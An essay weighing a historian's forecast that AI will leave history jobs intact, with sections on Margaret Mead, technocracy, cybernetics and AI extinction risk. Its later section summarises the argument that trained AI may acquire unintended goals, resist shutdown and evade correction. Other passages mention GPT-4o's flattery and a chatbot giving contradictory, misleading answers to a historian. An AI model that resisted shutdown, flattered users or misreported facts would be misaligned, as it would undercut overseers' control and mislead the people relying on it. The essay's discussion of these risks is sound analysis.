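The capabilities of AI models have changed very quickly, even in historical research. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, described giving OpenAI's newest model a problem he thought impossible. Yale owns an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and Humphries had spent many hours over several years trying to identify who drew it. The model named the artist in 22 minutes. It also located a little-known document in a paper archive and correctly predicted that the document would prove the case.

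Some readers objected that this wasn't typical of what historians do. Humphries then heard from Abe Zettek, a curator at Fort William Historical Park. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified the same man, Chabot, two years earlier while preparing a museum exhibit. Humphries (2026) explained in *The Implications of Fast History* that they had not published their work or posted it online, so the model could hardly have copied their answer. The two professionals had thought the problem worth years of intermittent work, and their research had followed a remarkably similar path.

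Humphries concludes that historians can't keep pace with such systems. He points to mathematics, where many researchers dismissed the first problems AI solved as unrepresentative, and AI then moved on to much harder ones. One of his examples is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026. The proof-checking program Lean can verify the proof, but human experts have yet to understand it. Humphries allows that history may not follow the same path. The sketchbook problem had one right answer that a document could confirm, and Breen thinks AI is suited to problems of that kind. Much historical argument is different, since no document will settle a question such as how much religion contributed to the English Civil War.

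Even on factual questions, people who use these tools need to know the subject. The historian Lorna Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked ChatGPT about a Nazi children's book from 1938. It gave the wrong author, then pointed her to a genuine reference in Goebbels's diary. In a later session it answered that the reference did not exist, and in another it linked to a neo-Nazi edition as if it were a scholarly resource. Waddington finds AI useful, and has built archival databases with it in days rather than months. But she noticed the errors only because she already knew the material, and a student might well have believed them. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but until they make almost none, a university has a practical reason to employ someone who can catch them.

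Individual adoption has also been fast. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison with electric motors fails here because anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything. However, the user count is a poor measure of how much work has changed, since it includes people who ask for a recipe as well as those who hand over half their job. Professional knowledge also lags behind the tools. According to *Generative AI and History in 2025*, what many historians knew about generative AI even six months earlier was often already out of date.

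Institutions have moved much more slowly, as Breen predicted. In autumn 2026 the Royal Historical Society was still commissioning essays on how university historians should teach in the age of AI. In one of them, *History is a human craft*, Dave Hitchcock (2026) argued that historians should usually refuse to let AI do the work in the classroom. His essay shows that some teachers are resisting on principle, which is one reason social change is slow, though it can't show what universities will do with their budgets.

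Breen's forecast still stands, but only ten months of its roughly 20 years have passed, and it would probably look just as good now if it were going to fail in 2032. The technical news doesn't refute it, since Breen expected the models to improve and has made discoveries with them himself. But the news does weaken one of his arguments. In February he relied partly on what historians can do and models can't, and by September he was saying that models could help solve open historical problems. The forecast now depends more on archives that no one has scanned and on students and regulators wanting a human in the room.

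### What would show him wrong

Breen doesn't define "fine", but he seems to mean that until about 2046, schools and universities will employ roughly as many historians and teachers as they do now, to do recognisably the same work.

A fall in the number of history posts wouldn't be enough to refute this, because it could have causes older than ChatGPT. American history degrees had already fallen by about 30% between 2008 and 2017. The evidence against Breen would be stronger if history departments shrank much faster than student numbers, and universities gave AI as the reason or had plainly handed the work over to it. It would be stronger still if accreditors, which approve degrees, accepted courses taught mostly by AI and employers treated the graduates like any others, because he relies on regulation to prevent that. A large drop in the cost of scanning archives would be an early warning,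 since it would remove much of the physical work that he thinks protects historians.

Breen could also be right that history teachers will keep their jobs but wrong about how the work will change. Suppose that in 2040 there are as many history teachers as now, but they mostly supervise students who learn from AI tutors, and few have paid time for research. Many of them would not call that fine, even though Breen had correctly predicted that they would keep their jobs.

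## Margaret Mead, technological hope and the fear of extinction

Breen comes closest to the fear of human extinction when he writes about Margaret Mead (1901–1978), an American anthropologist who made her name with *Coming of Age in Samoa* in 1928 and became one of the most famous scientists in the United States. He claims that she helped popularise both techno-optimism and the idea of existential risk. This is surprising because people who hold those two views about AI now tend to see each other as opponents.

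The "ideological divide" in his essay's title is probably the one that made headlines in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back four days later. The Free Press described the fight as one between effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and effective accelerationists. In its account, the altruists saw AI as an existential threat that needed regulation, while the accelerationists worried that people wouldn't fully embrace it. This is a bit too tidy, since the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and plenty of people who fear AI also expect it to do enormous good if it goes well.

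### Mead and the technocrats

Mead was optimistic about technology. In February 2024, Breen told Carroll, the physicist who hosts the podcast Mindscape, that Mead's larger mission was to create a "science of expanded consciousness". She thought science was making people more aware of their evolution and history, and that they could use this knowledge to decide the species' future. She hoped they would avoid another world war and eventually live beyond the Earth. In 1924 she wrote that she was also working for people a hundred years in the future.

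In December 1956 Mead gave a keynote speech, "Toward More Vivid Utopias", to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to Breen, she wanted scientists to work towards a better society with a concrete goal, instead of expecting a revolution or the end times to create it. Textor's *Introduction* to a collection of her writing about the future describes her long effort to alert leaders and citizens early, so that they could bring about what they wanted and prevent what they didn't.

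Mead is harder to connect with technocracy, which means rule by technical experts but is also the name of an American movement. Around 1920 the economist Thorstein Veblen suggested that engineers could run industry better than its owners, and a self-taught engineer called Howard Scott gathered a small group to work on the idea. The movement became a craze in the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. According to The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026), technocracy was briefly the "most discussed topic in America", and its ultimate aim was an anti-democratic state under a board of experts.

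Scott's followers argued that an economy based on prices couldn't cope with machines that made ever more goods with ever fewer workers. They proposed to measure the continent's output in units of energy and give every adult an equal share, in certificates that nobody could save or trade. Engineers would decide what to produce, and people would work about 16 hours a week from the age of 25 to 45. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* describes the movement as partly a faith, whose members worshipped "the myth of the engineer". *Technological parables and iconic illustrations* (Johnston, 2017) says the technocrats helped popularise what was later called the technological fix, the use of technology to solve social problems.

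Mead shared their belief that people could use science to improve society on purpose, but there is little sign that she was involved in the movement, and she distrusted its kind of planning. In a 1942 paper, she argued that social scientists who design an ideal society and then steer people into it undermine democracy, however good the design. She wanted them to choose a direction for change without planning the final result.

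This is hard to reconcile with her 1956 call for concrete goals. Anyone planning a good future with AI faces the same difficulty, since people tend to wait and hope when a goal is vague, but somebody may be tempted to impose a detailed goal on everyone else.

### The fear after Hiroshima

Mead also feared human extinction. In her memoir, *Blackberry Winter*, she recalled that after the bombing of Hiroshima she tore up a book she had nearly finished, because every sentence in it was out of date. Her third husband, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, wrote a memo as soon as he heard the news. Geoff Shullenberger explains in *Turn on, Tune in, Write Code*, his review of *Tripping on Utopia* for The New Atlantis, that Bateson argued direct combat had become intolerably dangerous, so psychological warfare would matter more. After the war, he and Mead joined other researchers who wanted a science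 that would help humanity survive what Breen calls "our species' vastly increased capacity for violence". Thirty years later, Mead helped organise a conference on the atmosphere and warned that many small choices could together endanger the whole planet.

It's less clear how far Mead popularised the concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present meaning in 2002, long after her death, and the idea is much older than she was. In 1826, Mary Shelley published a novel about the last man on Earth. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* discusses the historian Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, which traces how people discovered that their species could die out. The atomic scientists who campaigned against the bomb after 1945 probably did more than Mead to make extinction a public concern. Breen wrote only that she "helped", which is fair if read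 as a modest claim.

The reviewer complains that Moynihan criticises the billionaires building space rockets but shares their techno-optimism. Hope and fear go together quite naturally here, though. Anyone who thinks technology is powerful enough to transform human life has some reason to think it could also end it, and Mead believed both.

Mead has a more direct connection with AI through the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. She helped organise these meetings, which ran from 1946 to 1953, and edited the transcripts. Participants included the mathematicians John von Neumann and Claude Shannon. Breen told Carroll that any history of the origins of AI research should put Mead in the first chapter. She deserves a place there as an organiser and editor, but other people did the technical work.

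Another participant, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, anticipated the present worry about AI much more closely than Mead did. In 1960 he warned that if people give a task to a machine they can't effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

### A hope that went wrong

In *Tripping on Utopia*, Breen follows one of Mead's hopes from beginning to end. In 1930 she studied the Omaha people of Nebraska, many of whom had joined the Native American Church, which combined Christianity with the ritual use of peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. Mead saw their use of peyote as a way to rebuild a culture that conquest had badly damaged, not as a relic of an older way of life. She thought other modern people, who were also losing their traditions, could learn from them.

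Mead and Bateson's path from peyote to LSD was indirect. Breen told Carroll that they weren't thinking about psychedelic drugs before the Second World War. In the late 1930s they were studying trance in Bali, where they were particularly interested in the feeling that a person's self can move into someone else or even into an object.

This research had other uses during the war. Bateson joined the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA, where he looked for hypnotic patterns in a Nazi propaganda film and even played it backwards. He and Mead seem to have studied hypnosis in relation to German and Japanese psychology. Breen reads the documents, from around 1943, as groundwork for interrogating prisoners. Around the same time, the OSS asked a narcotics officer, George Hunter White, to test truth drugs in the real world. White's partner, the psychiatrist James Hamilton,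 became a lifelong friend of Mead and Bateson, and Breen can only wonder whether Hamilton told them about the work.

White later took part in MKUltra, the secret programme in which the CIA gave people LSD without their knowledge to see whether it could use the drug for brainwashing and mind control. In about 1954, Mead worked fairly closely with Harold Abramson, a CIA consultant who was, in Breen's view, probably the most influential psychedelic researcher of the 1950s. She planned to take LSD herself, and in a memo about it she mentioned a study in which a single dose had removed a fear of homosexuality. Mead was bisexual, and the government was then investigating its employees' private lives and treating gay and bisexual people as security threats.

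Mead kept putting off the experiment and apparently never went through with it. Breen found a newspaper clipping among her papers that described LSD as a truth drug, and he guesses that she feared revealing something that could harm her career. The CIA destroyed many of its records in the early 1970s, so parts of the story may never become clearer.

Carroll suggested that the wartime scientists had ended up doing terrible things, or had at least made it possible for others to do them. Breen disagreed that the scientists themselves had done terrible things, because they had idealistic motives and were trying to defeat Hitler. He accepted that the 1950s were murkier. Bateson came to oppose scientific work for the military and questioned the ethics of his own war work, while Mead kept her security clearance.

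Shullenberger notes that Breen never explicitly decides whether the hope failed because the Cold War agencies took over the research or because it was misguided from the start. Talking to Carroll, Breen leaned towards blaming bad choices and bad luck. In the late 1950s the film star Cary Grant could say publicly that LSD had helped him, and people rang his psychiatrist asking for appointments. Then the Harvard psychologist Timothy Leary turned psychedelics into a religion, they became part of a culture war, and researchers with careers to protect backed away. Breen doesn't think the eventual ban was inevitable. He prefers what the researcher Sidney Cohen called the anthropological approach, introducing a drug in careful stages, guided by an understanding of the society that will use it.

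Breen's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify Mead's original hope. Without the CIA and Leary, doctors might well have gone on using LSD to treat patients. It's a much bigger claim that the drug would have helped a whole society build a better culture, and nobody has shown that it could.

Mead and Bateson meant well and knew their subject, but they had little say over who used the research or for what. Breen doesn't draw this conclusion in the interview, but their experience suggests that people at AI companies who trust their own good intentions may have little control over how their work is used. However, LSD, unlike the AI systems some people fear, had no aims of its own, so the CIA could simply stop using it when it proved too unpredictable for mind control.

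### Machines and time to think

Mead had simpler hopes for ordinary machines. In an advice column of 1963, she expected automation to take over drudgery and leave people more time for thought. Breen took up the column in November 2025, in an essay that the website Digital Humanities Now made an Editors' Choice, *Can automation help make the humanities more human?*

Breen again recommended using language models to sort old texts and transcribe manuscripts, provided that the people using them for transcription are historians trained in old handwriting who spot-check the results. As an example of sorting, he suggested giving a model a seventeenth-century Latin religious book and asking it to classify every demon and djinn in it. Both uses fit Mead's prediction rather well.

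Breen fears that students will let generative AI do their thinking for them, and he would probably keep it out of schools before university.

In 1963 people had to keep to Mead's distinction between drudgery and thought, because a computer could sort punched cards but couldn't do their thinking for them. A language model can be given either kind of work, so its user has to decide what to keep, and a tired student with an essay due in the morning isn't well placed to decide. Beginners may not even know which work is drudgery. Transcribing a difficult manuscript is a chore for an expert, but the expert learned to read the handwriting by doing it.

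That is a good argument for Breen's caution about schools. But a ban would be harder to enforce at home than in a classroom, and it would only postpone the problem until university, where Breen lets students build final projects with Claude Code.

Mead's prediction also depended on people getting the time that machines saved. The technocrats promised a working week of about 16 hours, but full-time workers in the United States still work about 40, despite all the automation since. Employers can use the time that AI saves to ask for more work.

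### The argument about AI risk

Breen told Carroll that he sees talk of the singularity as another form of the utopianism Mead opposed. The singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which AI will have changed everything in ways nobody can foresee. People who think this way wait for something magical to happen, "for good or bad", and Breen finds their passivity unappealing. He also worries about cynicism, because each new class he teaches seems more pessimistic than the last. He would like people to recover some of Mead's practical optimism.

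It's a reasonable complaint about an attitude, but it doesn't apply to the people who have argued most forcefully that AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to agree to stop the development of superhuman AI, and nobody could call that passive. They set out their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares discussed it that October with Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*

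Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers grow a modern system's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so a system may acquire drives that worked in training but differ from what its makers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but those people acquired a taste for things like sugar and sex, and their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

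The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If the system were also far more capable than people, they couldn't stop it, and its plans might kill them as a side effect even if it had no wish to harm them.

GPT-4o's flattery is a small example of training producing behaviour nobody intended. OpenAI noticed the fault and withdrew the update within days, so the episode also shows developers correcting such behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether developers could still do so with a system that was more capable than they were and had a reason to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain they couldn't. Their evidence doesn't justify that confidence, because nobody has yet tried to correct such a system, but even a much lower chance of failure would be a serious danger.

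In the interview with Carroll and in his essays on the humanities, reading, writing and automation, Breen gives no probability of catastrophe and does not answer this argument in any detail. These sources don't support calling him either a sceptic about AI risk or a believer in it.

Breen's kind of history can still help explain why the idea appeals to people. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) separates how predictions of technological doom spread from how plausible each one is. Their closest match before modern times is the millenarian movement, a Christian group that expects the present order to end soon and a perfect one to replace it. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) finds a similar promise in the dream that technology will mend a broken world and free the mind from the body. Critics who speak of "doomerism", an informal and often dismissive name for the expectation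 that AI will probably end in catastrophe, sometimes mean that it is a religion of this sort.

If they are right about the belief's appeal, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true, as with earlier alarms. That does not weaken the argument about training and unintended aims.

Mead's own fear is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because people describe it in apocalyptic terms. After 1945 many people talked about the bomb in the language of the Last Judgement, and the danger was real.

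A historian can also uncover what an idea takes for granted. At the Macy conferences, researchers learned to describe people and machines in the same terms, such as feedback and purpose, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar vocabulary when they write about what an AI wants. Wiener's warning applies to any machine that keeps steering towards a result when something gets in its way, even if the machine has no desires like a person's, as a critic could object. Researchers can test whether an AI system does this by giving it a task, putting obstacles in its way, such as trying to shut it down, and watching what it does.
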